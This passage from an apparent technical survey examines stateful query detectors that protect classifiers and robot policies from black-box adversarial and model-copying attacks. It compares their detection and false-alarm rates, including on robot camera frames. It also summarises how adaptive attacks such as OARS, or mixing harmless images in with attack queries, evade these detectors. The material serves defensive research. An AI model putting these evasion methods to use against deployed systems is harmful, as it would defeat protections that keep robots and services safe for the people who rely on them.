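Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, argue that closing accounts won't stop an attacker who can open new ones. When they let attackers switch accounts after each alarm, Chen and colleagues' detector flagged only 1% to 2% of the queries and the attacks succeeded as often as before. Blacklight compares each query with everyone's earlier queries and refuses to answer those that match. It works as follows:

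1. Add a secret random number to each colour value, wrap around at 255, divide by 50 and round down. Small changes to the image usually disappear in the rounding.
2. Write all the rounded values in one long row.
3. Slide a window along the row one value at a time, and compute a hash of each window's contents. A hash is a number that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The window holds 20 values for small images and 50 for ImageNet pictures.
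4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any single earlier query.

A small example shows why this works. Image A has eight grey pixels with the values 12, 63, 118, 171, 205, 90, 34 and 148. Image B, the attacker's next query, changes every pixel by 2 or 3 levels, to 15, 61, 121, 168, 208, 87, 31 and 151. Image C is unrelated. The example uses windows of three values and fingerprints of three made-up hashes, and it leaves out the secret number.

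| Image | Rounded values | Hashes of the six windows | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 2 3 4 1 0 2 | 417, 862, 95, 730, 958, 548 | 958, 862, 730 |
| B | 0 1 2 3 4 1 0 3 | 417, 862, 95, 730, 958, 791 | 958, 862, 791 |
| C | 4 0 3 0 2 4 1 3 | 624, 133, 907, 282, 510, 876 | 907, 876, 624 |

Every pixel changed between A and B, but only the last one crossed a rounding boundary, so only one window changed. The two fingerprints share two of their three hashes, so the detector flags B. It lets C through because C shares none.

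An earlier version of the work, by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), gives an upper bound on the chance that two images match. If an image has $N$ windows, $D$ of them differ between the two images, the fingerprint keeps $S$ hashes and a match needs more than $T$ in common, the bound is

$$Q^{+}(D)=\sum_{k=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-D)}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k}}{\binom{N}{S}}$$

This bound is the chance of drawing more than $T$ unchanged windows when picking $S$ at random. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,053 windows, it is about 99.8% if 70% of the windows are unchanged, 44% if half are, and 0.1% if 30% are. The measured rates followed the bound closely. Blacklight therefore separates attack queries sharply from harmless ones, as long as the attacker's changes leave well over half of the windows unchanged.

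In the 2022 tests, the researchers ran eight attacks on four image classifiers, with up to 100,000 queries per run. Blacklight detected every run. It detected the Boundary Attack after 18 to 42 queries on average, and flagged about 64% of that attack's queries on the three small-image tasks and 95% on ImageNet. It detected the other seven attacks after two to eight queries on average, and flagged more than 96% of their queries. When Blacklight refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded. Without Blacklight, HopSkipJump succeeded on 99% of the ImageNet pictures.

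Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the standard test images and 0.37% on a million ImageNet photos. It also detected every run of Sparse-RS, an attack that searches for a patch that works on many images. Of these tests, this is the closest to an attack on a robot, although Sparse-RS adds its patches digitally.

### Perceptual hashing

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. An ordinary hash, like the ones Blacklight applies to its windows, changes completely when a single input value changes.

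According to Hooda and colleagues, PIHA blurs the image slightly and keeps only the hue, discarding how strong or bright each colour is. It then adds up the hues in each block of 7 by 7 pixels and records how the block compares with its neighbours. In their tests, PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight on images of 32 by 32 pixels. On ImageNet, both detectors became less effective once the attacker's random steps had a standard deviation above 0.01.

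*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS has since bypassed several similarity detectors. The paper's method instead compares the changes between successive queries.

### PRADA's test for model copying

Querying a model to train a surrogate is called model extraction. The defender can't see the attacker later use the surrogate to search for an attack, so the extraction queries are the last chance to detect anything before the finished attack arrives.

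Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, try to detect this stage. For each query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest stored query from the same client that received the same label. Juuti and colleagues expect these distances to follow roughly a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, when the client is harmless. An attacker who makes new queries by changing old ones in fixed steps produces many nearly equal distances, which show up as a spike. PRADA waits for at least 100 distances, removes the outliers and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

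$$W=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\,d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar d$ is their mean, and $a_i$ are constants derived from the values expected in an ordered sample from a normal distribution. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and lower otherwise. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold.

PRADA detected one well-known copying attack on a handwritten-digit model after 120 queries, with no false alarms. The attack had sent about 100 natural images before switching to artificial ones, so PRADA detected it soon after the switch. On a road-sign model, PRADA missed one of four attacks when its threshold was set to avoid all false alarms.

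PRADA does not detect attackers who use only natural images. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to KnockoffNets, an attack that copies a model by sending it natural images from another dataset.

### Camera frames

The four detectors make different assumptions about harmless inputs, and a robot's camera violates each of them in some way.

| Detector | What it compares | Assumption about harmless inputs |
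|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Learned encodings, per account | Nobody sends dozens of versions of one picture |
| Blacklight | Short runs of colour values, across all accounts | Two inputs rarely agree in most of their rounded values |
| PIHA | The coarse layout of hues | Different inputs have different layouts |
| PRADA | Distances between queries with the same label, per client | The distances follow a bell curve |

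A delivery robot that waits at a kerb and processes ten images a second would add 51 near-identical images to the history of Chen and colleagues' detector in about five seconds. If the robot stood there all day, the detector could raise nearly 17,000 false alarms. Small movements wouldn't prevent these alarms, because the detector's encoder was trained to ignore slight shifts and changes in brightness.

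Storing only one image per encounter would avoid these false alarms, but it would also delay real ones. The person outside the flats shows the robot one sign a day, so the first alarm could come no earlier than day 51, long after the ninth sign had worked.

Blacklight needs only one match, but it must be nearly exact. With its ImageNet settings, a window stays the same only if none of its 50 values crosses a rounding boundary. If camera noise changes each value by one level on average, about 2% of the values cross a boundary. If the crossings are independent, 36% of the windows stay the same, and two images of the same scene have less than a 2% chance of matching. In plain areas such as sky, the crossings cluster and more windows stay the same. A waiting robot adds 600 images a minute, so a match would probably occur before long. In Li and colleagues' own test on video, 1.74% of frames caused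 false alarms even after they had removed exact duplicates.

Two encounters on different days differ much more. If the values change by five levels on average, only about 0.5% of the windows stay the same, and a match is practically impossible. Blacklight could therefore mistake the queries of a stationary robot for an attack, but fail to detect an attacker who shows the robot nine versions of a sign over nine days.

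This method suits a hosted policy better, because an attacker there can paste different patches into exactly the same photograph, as DURA would. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square patch covering 5% of the area affects only about 7% of the windows, so two queries with different patches would almost certainly match.

Because PIHA's hash is coarse, it should tolerate more noise than Blacklight's, but it is also more likely to match successive views of the same street. PIHA's reliance on hue may be a problem outdoors, since grey surfaces such as road and concrete have no clear hue and a little noise can change the measured value a lot.

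Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a simulation of an approaching car, using 207 sequences of 30 pictures that each showed one road sign from closer and closer. Pictures were close together within a sequence but far apart between sequences, so the distances did not follow a bell curve. The threshold needed to catch all four copying attacks on the road-sign model caused many false alarms on these sequences, and Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

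### Instructions

The text version of Blacklight replaces each word with a list of numbers representing its meaning, then hashes windows as before. Against three attacks on a film review classifier, it flagged more than 99.7% of the queries, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

Robot owners give short commands and repeat them, whereas film reviews are long and two people rarely write the same one. The second time someone asks a robot to bring a cup, the fingerprint matches completely. With Chen and colleagues' design, a warehouse arm that receives the same picking order all day would trigger an alarm on the 51st order. PRADA would compute a distance of zero for each repeat, and these zeros would form a spike much like the one an attacker produces.

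Ignoring exact repeats would remove most of these false alarms. This is safe for a classifier that always gives the same answer, because an attacker learns nothing by asking twice. A robot's behaviour varies, however, so an attacker may have to repeat one phrase many times to find out how often it works, and ignoring repeats would hide these trials.

Comparing the wording of queries also helps little against attacks like RoboPAIR, in which a language model can rewrite the whole request after each refusal. An encoder trained on meaning might group the versions together, but it would also group an owner's harmless requests for the same chore.

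### Joint readings

Joint readings, the angles and speeds that a robot's own sensors report, fit the assumptions worst of all. An arm at rest that reports 200 times a second produces 51 near-identical readings in a quarter of a second, and an arm on a production line repeats the same movement thousands of times. PRADA would find one cluster of tiny distances while the arm rests and another of larger ones while it moves, as with the road signs. One set of angles from a seven-joint arm has only seven values, too few to fill one of Blacklight's windows, so the detector would have to join several readings into a longer row.

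An outsider can't set a robot's wheel and position readings without breaking into the robot or pushing it, so these readings are unlikely to reveal the attacker's queries. They are more useful as a record of the robot's responses. They would show five unexplained stops at the same point on a delivery route, even if the camera images of the attacker's five signs had nothing in common.

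## How well detectors hold up against attackers who know of them

An attacker who suspects that a detector is running can study it the same way they study the model, by sending queries and observing the responses. The service refuses queries that are too close to earlier ones and answers the rest, so the attacker learns a little more about where the threshold lies from each response. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this leak as one of the main reasons similarity detectors fail.

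The leak is more useful to attackers when they give up less for each reaction. With Chen and colleagues' detector, an attacker gets at most one alarm every 51 queries and loses an account each time. Blacklight gives a verdict on every query, and an attacker who is refused loses only that query. Refusing queries rather than banning accounts dealt with attackers who switch accounts, but it also made the detector much easier to study.

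The adaptive attack OARS, published in 2023, raised attackers' success rate against the detectors of the time from near 0% to near 100% on several datasets. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports a newer attack that also evaded the Blacklight detector. A stricter threshold would also flag more harmless queries, a trade-off that Hooda and colleagues describe, so several groups have instead changed what the detector compares.

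### Four newer defences

Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, examines how queries descend from one another. GWAD (Park and colleagues, CVPR 2025) compares the changes between queries. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the usual comparison of images but uses a better-trained encoder. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several warning signs to protect a malware classifier.

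| Defence | Tested on | Detection | False positive rate | Strongest adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | Handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, celebrity faces | 96% of attack queries | 0.04% | OARS succeeds in 4% of attacks on average, 20% at worst |
| GWAD | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Over 99% for each of six attacks | 0% and 0.03% | Ten harmless images per attack query cut detection to about 0%, and an added filter restores it to over 99% |
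| AdvQDet | CIFAR-10, ImageNet, traffic signs, flowers, pets | 97% of attacks within three queries, 99% within five | None in the main results | An attacker who knows the whole detector still triggers it within five queries |
| MalProtect | Two sets of Android malware, one of Windows malware | At most about 20% of attacks get through | Plotted only, close to that of the unprotected classifier | An attacker with full knowledge does not do significantly better |

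The detection rates in the table can't be used to rank the four detectors because they measure different things. QPA's 96% is the share of queries detected, while AdvQDet's 97% is the share of whole attacks detected.

### How queries descend from one another

QPA turns the query history into a graph in which each query is a point linked to the most similar earlier query. The link's weight is the share of hashes that the two queries have in common. QPA uses PIHA's hashes for colour images. It leaves out links weaker than a threshold, which it sets from the similarities among about 1,000 harmless starting images.

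Most attacks create each query by changing an earlier one, so their queries join up into one large graph. Harmless queries mostly stay separate, and in one test 84% of them had no link at all. QPA scores each connected graph $G$ by adding up its weights:

$$\text{score}(G)=\sum_{e\in G} w_e$$

Suppose an attacker spreads 200 queries so far apart that each shares only 20% of its hashes with the nearest earlier one. The score is $199\times 0.2\approx 40$. Two nearly identical holiday photos that share 95% of their hashes score 0.95. A detector that flags any pair above 50% would flag the photos and miss the attack. Averaging the weights instead of summing them has the same problem, since the average is 0.2 for the attack and 0.95 for the photos.

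QPA then looks for graphs with unusually high scores, using Grubbs's test for outliers:

$$G_{\text{test}}=\frac{Y_{\max}-\bar Y}{s}$$

Here $Y_{\max}$ is the highest score, $\bar Y$ the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. If 19 graphs score 1 and the attack's graph scores 40, the result is about 4.2. The critical value for 20 graphs at QPA's 1% level is about 2.9, so the attack's graph counts as an outlier. A small neural network then checks whether the outlier has the shape of an attack. Removing that check raised the average false positive rate from zero to 5.29% in a test with HopSkipJump.

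In the main tests, only 1% of the queries came from attackers. At its average rates, QPA would detect 96 of the 100 attack queries in a stream of 10,000 and raise about four false alarms. But it needs about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with about five for Blacklight.

OARS attacks succeeded on average 78% of the time against Blacklight, 88% against PIHA and 4% against QPA. QPA did worst against the Square Attack on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 20% of the time. On some images this attack finishes within ten queries, and QPA doesn't evaluate a graph until it contains about 15 queries. But OARS targets detectors that compare pairs of queries, so the 4% doesn't show how well QPA would hold up against an attack designed for its graph score.

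QPA also clears its history every 24 hours. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who stops at each detection and waits for the next reset would need 333 days on average, though that average includes some very slow attacks. The Square Attack on ImageNet needs 346 queries on average and triggers a detection after about 18, so by the same arithmetic it would take 19 days. At one sign a day, the person outside the flats wouldn't have to wait for resets, because no two signs would ever be in the same graph.

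### The changes between queries

GWAD ignores what the images look like and examines how each differs from the one before. If $x_i$ is the latest query, the update is $\delta_i=x_i-x_{i-1}$, and GWAD computes the cosine of the angle between successive updates:

$$DS_i=\frac{\delta_{i-1}\cdot\delta_i}{\|\delta_{i-1}\|\,\|\delta_i\|}$$

A value of 1 means that two updates point the same way, and −1 means that they are opposite. Many attacks produce characteristic values. HopSkipJump adds random changes $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ to the same image, so the updates are $u_2-u_1$ and $u_3-u_2$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors of this kind are almost at right angles and have almost the same length $r$. All the products between different vectors therefore nearly vanish, which leaves

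$$DS\approx\frac{-r^2}{\sqrt2\,r\cdot\sqrt2\,r}=-0.5$$

NES tests each random change in both directions. Its updates alternate between $-2u_1$ and $u_1+u_2$, and the same calculation gives $-2r^2/(2r\cdot\sqrt2\,r)\approx-0.71$.

The value alone does not reveal an attack, because three unrelated photographs also behave roughly like three independent vectors. For harmless CIFAR-10 images, Park and colleagues measured a mean of −0.49, almost the same as HopSkipJump's. But the harmless values were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.39, whereas theory predicts about 0.014 for random noise on an image of that size. GWAD therefore collects the last 256 values in a histogram and uses a small neural network to classify its shape. With only 16 values, the network could still detect attacks but was worse at identifying which attack was being used.

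OARS makes queries look less alike but mostly preserves this pattern. On CIFAR-10, three versions of OARS never succeeded against GWAD, and a fourth succeeded 5% of the time. The same four succeeded 75% to 98% of the time against Blacklight.

A simpler method, mixing harmless images in with the attack queries, defeated GWAD. Detection remained perfect up to 1.5 harmless images per attack query, fell to about 80% at two and was almost zero at ten. On a busy server, other customers' images would presumably have the same effect unless the host separated each customer's queries. Park and colleagues added a filter that reduces each image to a small outline drawing and passes it to GWAD only if it resembles one of the last 100, which brought detection back above 99%. But the filter relies on similarity, and OARS is good at evading similarity checks. The paper reports no test of an attacker who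 combines OARS with harmless images.

GWAD raised no false alarms on images from a moving vehicle, but it flagged 18% of successive film frames. A stationary robot could be a harder case because its camera repeatedly records the same scene with fresh sensor noise. The update from one frame to the next is then the difference between two independent random vectors. In theory, the cosines between consecutive updates should cluster tightly around −0.5, the same pattern that HopSkipJump produces.

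### An encoder trained against attacks

AdvQDet compares each query with all earlier ones from every user, as Blacklight does, but uses encodings from CLIP instead of hashes. Wang and colleagues leave CLIP's image encoder largely as it is and train 20 extra inputs that change how it responds. For two versions $i$ and $j$ of the same picture, the training loss is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

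where $s_{ik}$ is the similarity between the encodings of $i$ and another image $k$ in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close images from distant ones. Take $\tau=0.1$ and three unrelated images, each with a similarity of 0.1. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is about 0.001. If it is only 0.2, the loss is 0.74, and training pushes the two encodings together.

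Wang and colleagues apply this loss twice with equal weight. The first time, the two versions differ by ordinary edits such as cropping. The second time, they also contain adversarial changes of up to 8/255, which prepares the encoder for attackers who try to make related images look unrelated. AdvQDet flags a query if its similarity to any earlier query exceeds 0.95 for small images or 0.9 for larger ones.

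None of the seven ordinary attacks succeeded against AdvQDet on any of the five datasets. On the traffic-sign dataset, the closest of the five to what a robot deals with, AdvQDet detected six of the attacks within five queries every time and the seventh 96% of the time. Six attacks strengthened with OARS also never succeeded on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

These results are difficult to judge without a false positive rate. A detector that flagged everything would also stop every attack, after even fewer queries. AdvQDet may flag far less than that, but its encoder is trained to match a picture with rotated or cropped copies of it, so two harmless photographs of the same street corner could easily match too.

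In the hardest test, the attacker knew every detail of the encoder. The similarity scores dropped slightly, but AdvQDet still detected the attack within the first five queries. The attack also needed roughly 100 times as many queries to converge. Wang and colleagues show how the similarity changes over the first 50 queries but give no success rate for this attacker, so the test is better evidence of early detection than of whether a patient attacker would eventually succeed.

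This kind of attacker matters more for robots than for online services. An online service can keep its encoder on a server, but a detector that runs on the robot is sold with it. A buyer who gains root access could presumably copy the detector and test attacks on the copy without alerting anyone.

### Several indicators for malware

The malware classifiers that Rashid and Such protect describe each program as a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the program uses a certain function, permission or network address. Attackers can't make tiny changes as they could to an image's pixel values, so they have to add or remove whole features without breaking the program. Successive queries can therefore be quite far apart, and detectors that rely only on similarity between queries did badly.

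MalProtect computes six scores for each query. One measures how close the query is to the nearest earlier one:

$$S_1=-\frac{d_{\min}-\bar d}{\bar d}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the number of features that differ between the new query and the nearest earlier one, and $\bar d$ is the average number that differ between programs in the training data. If programs usually differ in 50 features and the new query differs from an old one in only five, the score is 0.9. Another score counts shared features, and two measure whether a program has an unusually large number of features. The last two use an autoencoder, which compresses each program and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the program is unlike those in the training data or the history. A trained model then combines the six scores into one decision.

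Against an attacker with the classifier's training data, MalProtect cut the average evasion rate from 84%, 94% and 91% on the three datasets to 13%, 5% and 6%. It usually detected the attack within two to six queries. Rashid and Such then designed an attack that used full knowledge of the six indicators to try to make every query look normal. This attack did not do significantly better, and in some cases it did worse, probably because it removed features that had helped to fool the classifier. They could run it only on the two Android datasets. It is also just one strategy, designed by the people who built the defence, so a more determined attacker might find a better one.

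MalProtect's decisions depended most on the autoencoder's error relative to the training data, which can be checked without any query history. Its success is therefore partly evidence for detecting unusual inputs one at a time, the approach that had failed for images. It is also doubtful that this success would carry over to robots, which regularly encounter unusual but harmless things.

### Conflicting measurements of the 2023 attack

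Lee and colleagues also ran OARS against Blacklight, and it succeeded much less often than in the original report, where its success rate was near 100%. OARS never succeeded on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it succeeded in 35% of attacks based on HopSkipJump and 55% of those based on the Boundary Attack. Two of the studies above tested the same combinations.

| Study | Images per dataset | Query cap | Limit on the change | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump / Boundary | ImageNet, HopSkipJump / Boundary |
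|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 for CIFAR-10, 100 for ImageNet | 100,000 | 0.05 | 100% / 100% | 93% / 37% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 100,000 | 0.05, normalised | 82% / 98% | 50% / 38% |
| Lee and colleagues | 20 | 50,000 | None stated | 0% / 0% | 35% / 55% |

On ImageNet, much of the disagreement could be due to chance. With only 20 images, a measured 35% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 59%, and a measured 55% with a true rate from about 32% to 77%. Li, Zhang and colleagues' results fall within those ranges. Only Wang and colleagues' 93% for HopSkipJump conflicts with both of the other studies.

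Chance can't explain the gap between the CIFAR-10 results, so something in the studies' set-ups must differ. One study recorded no successes in 20 attempts, which rules out a true success rate above about 17%, but the others measured 82% or more. Park and colleagues also found a 75% success rate for the HopSkipJump version.

The query caps probably explain part of the difference between Lee and colleagues' results and Wang and colleagues'. Without any defence, Lee and colleagues' attacks needed about 20,000 to 24,000 queries with HopSkipJump and 30,000 to 35,000 with the Boundary Attack. Their cap of 50,000 therefore allowed only about twice as many queries as HopSkipJump needed, and about one and a half times as many as the Boundary Attack needed. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the OARS versions needed about 440 and 610 queries without a defence, so the cap of 100,000 allowed more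 than 160 times as many. If Blacklight made an attack need five times as many queries, the attack would fail under Lee and colleagues' cap but succeed under Wang and colleagues'.

The long searches without a defense also suggest that Lee and colleagues required a smaller change to the image. They write that OARS did produce adversarial examples, but only with so much noise that it defeated the purpose. They do not state a limit on the noise, so we cannot tell how many of their failures would have counted as successes in other studies.

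The 0% is therefore poor evidence that Blacklight is safe from an attacker who knows about it, especially as Lee and colleagues' own attack evaded it. Blacklight probably slows such an attacker down, with the outcome depending on how many queries the attacker can make and how conspicuous the altered input is allowed to be. Someone holding up a sign to a robot can change the sign as much as they like, which favours the attacker, but they could hardly show it 50,000 times.

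### Noise that helps both sides

Chen and colleagues had to disguise their queries deliberately, but on the street, changes in light, viewing angle and camera noise disguise them without any effort by the attacker. The closest measurement comes from digital images. Lee and colleagues made sequences of 50 copies of one picture, each with fresh random noise, and Blacklight at its default settings flagged 97 of 100 sequences on CIFAR-10 and 76 of 100 on ImageNet. Noise alone was therefore a poor disguise for a long sequence, but a shorter sequence gives Blacklight fewer pairs of images to match. Fifty images form 1,225 pairs, so even if only one pair in a thousand matched, about 71% of sequences would contain a match. Nine signs form only 36 pairs, so the chance would be under 4%. Changes in angle and sunlight also alter an image more systematically than random noise does, so the experiment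 probably overstates how well Blacklight would recognise a repeated sign outdoors.

AdvQDet's encoder should cope better with such changes, since Wang and colleagues trained it to ignore similar ones. QPA might link some of the images if their hashes still overlap a little. GWAD would have more trouble, because the robot's own movement would account for most of the difference between consecutive images and could hide the attacker's pattern.

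The same noise hinders the attacker, and measuring something finer than success or failure helps only partly. Suppose the attacker measures how far from a sign the robot begins to slow down, and this distance varies by about 30 centimetres from one pass to the next. To confirm a change that adds 10 centimetres on average, the attacker would need about 141 passes with each version, by the usual statistical standard:

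$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 15.7\times\frac{30^2}{10^2}\approx 141$$

Here $\sigma$ is the variation between passes and $\Delta$ is the effect of the change. At 30 seconds a pass, comparing the two versions would take more than two hours. If the change added 60 centimetres instead, four passes with each version would be enough. Noise therefore most hinders attacks that improve a sign in small steps, which are also the attacks that query detectors handle best.

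The repeated passes also give the defender more images. If the robot can align the sign across the 300 or so images from one pass, averaging them reduces independent camera noise by a factor of about 17. Averaging can't remove a shadow that lies across the sign for the whole pass.

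## Why a robot's ordinary inputs can look like an attack

Query detectors can mistake a waiting robot's camera frames for an attack, because each frame is almost the same as the last.

Li and colleagues built Blacklight on the premise that harmless queries are rarely as similar to each other as an attacker's. In the early version of their work, an attacker's consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet photos. Successive frames from a robot's camera can easily be that close too. If two unrelated photos differ by about 60 levels (out of 255) in each colour value, and two frames from a stationary robot differ by one level because of sensor noise, the frames are about 60 times closer together than the photos.

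### How similar successive frames are

The best measurements of how similar a robot's consecutive frames are come from research on speeding up robot policies by not processing the same image content twice. In *Reducing Temporal Redundancy for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Inference*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how a policy's vision model represents each small patch of two adjacent frames. For most patches, the cosine similarity was above 0.98, where 1 means the two representations point the same way. AdvQDet, the detector by Wang and colleagues, flags larger images at a similarity of 0.9. The two numbers come from different models, and AdvQDet compares whole images rather than patches, so this is only a hint that it would flag many harmless frames.

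A policy can also reuse much of its earlier computation without performing worse. In *Text-Vision Synergistic Token Caching*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenVLA-OFT reuse stored results for about half of the image patches. It completed 97.55% of its simulated tasks, compared with 97.15% when it recomputed everything.

How much consecutive frames differ depends on where the camera is. *VLA-Cache* (2025) reports that in robot manipulation, they often differ only around the arm and the object it is handling. *DepthCache* (2026) adds that wrist-mounted cameras give blurred images while the arm is travelling. A wrist camera should therefore cause fewer false matches than a fixed one, at least until the arm slows down for close work.

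### A test with security-camera stills

Lee and colleagues measured the problem using stills from fixed cameras. They gave each detector 400 sequences of 50 images, 100 of each type. The attack sequences were the first 50 queries from five different attacks. With the ImageNet settings, the detectors flagged the following numbers of sequences:

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
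|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated ImageNet pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with fresh noise each time | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight caught every attack but also flagged 96 of the 100 harmless camera sequences. It flagged 18 sequences of unrelated pictures, about as many as expected from its false-match rate for single pictures. If each picture has a 0.37% chance of a false match, a run of 50 has about a 17% chance of at least one.

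Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight by searching for the settings with the highest overall accuracy. Since three quarters of the sequences were harmless, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 75% of the time. The tuned version was right 85% of the time, raising no false alarms but missing 59 attacks. Tuning evidently wasn't enough to separate attacks from camera stills.

### Testing the confidence scores as well

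Lee and colleagues designed the two-phase detector. Its first phase finds groups of similar queries, much as Blacklight does, and its second phase checks whether the model's confidence scores look like the result of a search. Because the second phase can remove false alarms, the first can flag more queries.

Blacklight's rounding has a weakness that the first phase tries to fix. An attacker can shift one colour value in each window by a full rounding step, which changes every hash but leaves most of the picture alone. Lee and colleagues added this trick to the Boundary Attack and evaded Blacklight. Their alternative, salted randomised quantisation, adds a secret number (the salt) before rounding, then randomly moves some of the rounded values up by one. For a colour value $x$, the chance of moving up is

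$$P(\text{up})=\frac{1}{w}\cdot\frac{x \bmod q}{q}$$

where $q$ is the rounding step and $w$ is the number of values in a window. With the ImageNet settings, $q$ is 80 and $w$ is 50. A value of 120 is halfway between two multiples of 80, so it has a 1% chance of moving up. If the values are spread evenly between multiples of 80, about 39% of windows contain at least one value that moves. The same image therefore gives slightly different windows each time, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out how large a change is needed to escape detection. The rounding step is also coarser than Blacklight's 50, so the change has to be larger.

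When a group contains at least 15 similar queries, it goes to the second phase. The detector takes the label that the model gave the first image and follows the score for that label through the group. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the score tends to shift gradually. Lee and colleagues expect the scores for harmless camera frames to be independent of one another. To tell the two apart, they use the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for serial correlation, which means that values close together in a sequence are related:

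$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $r_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ places apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. The test turns $Q$ into a p-value, the chance of getting a $Q$ at least this large if the scores were independent. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.025.

They chose this threshold using the Square Attack and random harmless pictures. With 15 queries per sequence, it caught every attack and flagged 2% of the harmless sequences. A threshold of 0.01 flagged no harmless sequences but caught only 52% of the attacks, and a threshold of 0.005 caught 17%. A defender who wants fewer false alarms would probably have to wait for longer sequences.

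In the main test, the two-phase detector caught all 100 attacks and flagged none of the 300 harmless sequences, with both the ImageNet and the CIFAR-10 settings. This is a clear improvement on Blacklight, but 100 camera sequences are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. Zero false positives in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. The threshold implies a rate of about 2.5% for sequences that reach the second phase, even if the scores are independent. At that rate, a robot that filled one 50-frame sequence every five seconds would have about 18 false alarms an hour.

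The detector also needs to collect several queries before it can identify an attack. In a separate test with mixed streams, it took an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The person outside the flats needed only nine signs, so even if each sign counted as one query and the first phase classed them all as similar, the second phase would not have started.

### A false positive rate that depends on the mix

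For the mixed streams, Lee and colleagues report an average "false positive rate" of 0.06 on ImageNet, compared with zero in the test above. Here they define the rate as the share of flagged queries that are harmless, instead of the usual share of harmless queries that the detector flags.

The share of flagged queries that are harmless depends on how many attack queries the stream contains. Take a detector that flags every attack query and 1% of the harmless ones, and give it 7,000 harmless queries:

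| Attack queries in the stream | Flagged attack queries | Flagged harmless queries | Harmless share of flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 70 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 41% |
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 88% |

The detector is equally good in all three cases, so we can infer little from a 0.06 measured on one stream about a robot that rarely meets an attacker. What Lee and colleagues measured is also unclear. They define the "true positive rate" for these streams as the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack, so the two rates should add up to 1. But default Blacklight's averages on ImageNet are 0.91 and 0.42, so at least one of the definitions must differ from the calculation behind the numbers.

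### What changes when the camera moves

Nobody seems to have published a test of the two-phase detector on a robot or any other moving camera. It would probably raise more false alarms there, because a moving robot's confidence scores are unlikely to be independent.

As a robot approaches a sign, the sign gets larger and sharper in the image. *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a classifier is more likely to get a traffic sign wrong when it is far away and the image has low resolution. The score for the correct label should therefore tend to rise during the approach. If 15 scores rise in a perfectly straight line, the correlation between neighbours is 0.8. Considering only neighbours ($h=1$), the test gives

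$$Q=\frac{15\times17\times0.8^2}{14}\approx 11.7$$

and a p-value of about 0.0006, far below the threshold. The detector would raise an alarm over an ordinary sign.

Real scores also jump around from frame to frame, which weakens the correlation. But if the score rises from 60% to 90% over the 15 frames, with random variation of about 5 percentage points, the correlation still averages about 0.6. That is above the level needed for an alarm, and this level falls as the sequence gets longer:

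| Scores in the sequence | Time at 10 frames a second | Correlation between neighbours that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 seconds | 0.53 |
| 50 | 5 seconds | 0.31 |
| 300 | 30 seconds | 0.13 |

Over a 30-second approach with the same random variation, a steady rise of only about 7 percentage points would trigger an alarm roughly half the time. More data makes the test better at finding serial correlation, whether or not an attacker caused it.

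The detector could make this worse because it tracks the label that the model gave the first image, and during an approach that label is the most likely to be wrong. If the model first labels a distant speed limit sign as a stop sign and then switches to the correct label, the score for "stop sign" falls from frame to frame, just as it would during an attack that tries to remove the original label.

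Some harmless changes are abrupt. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic sign recognition on vehicle hardware, describes labels that flicker because of motion blur, passing obstructions and sudden changes in light. If these disturbances are independent from frame to frame, they reduce the serial correlation and make a false alarm less likely. But the study also describes a partly hidden sign whose label alternates between two similar classes over several seconds. If the label switches every two seconds, it stays the same for 20 frames at a time, and the correlation between neighbouring frames is about 0.9.

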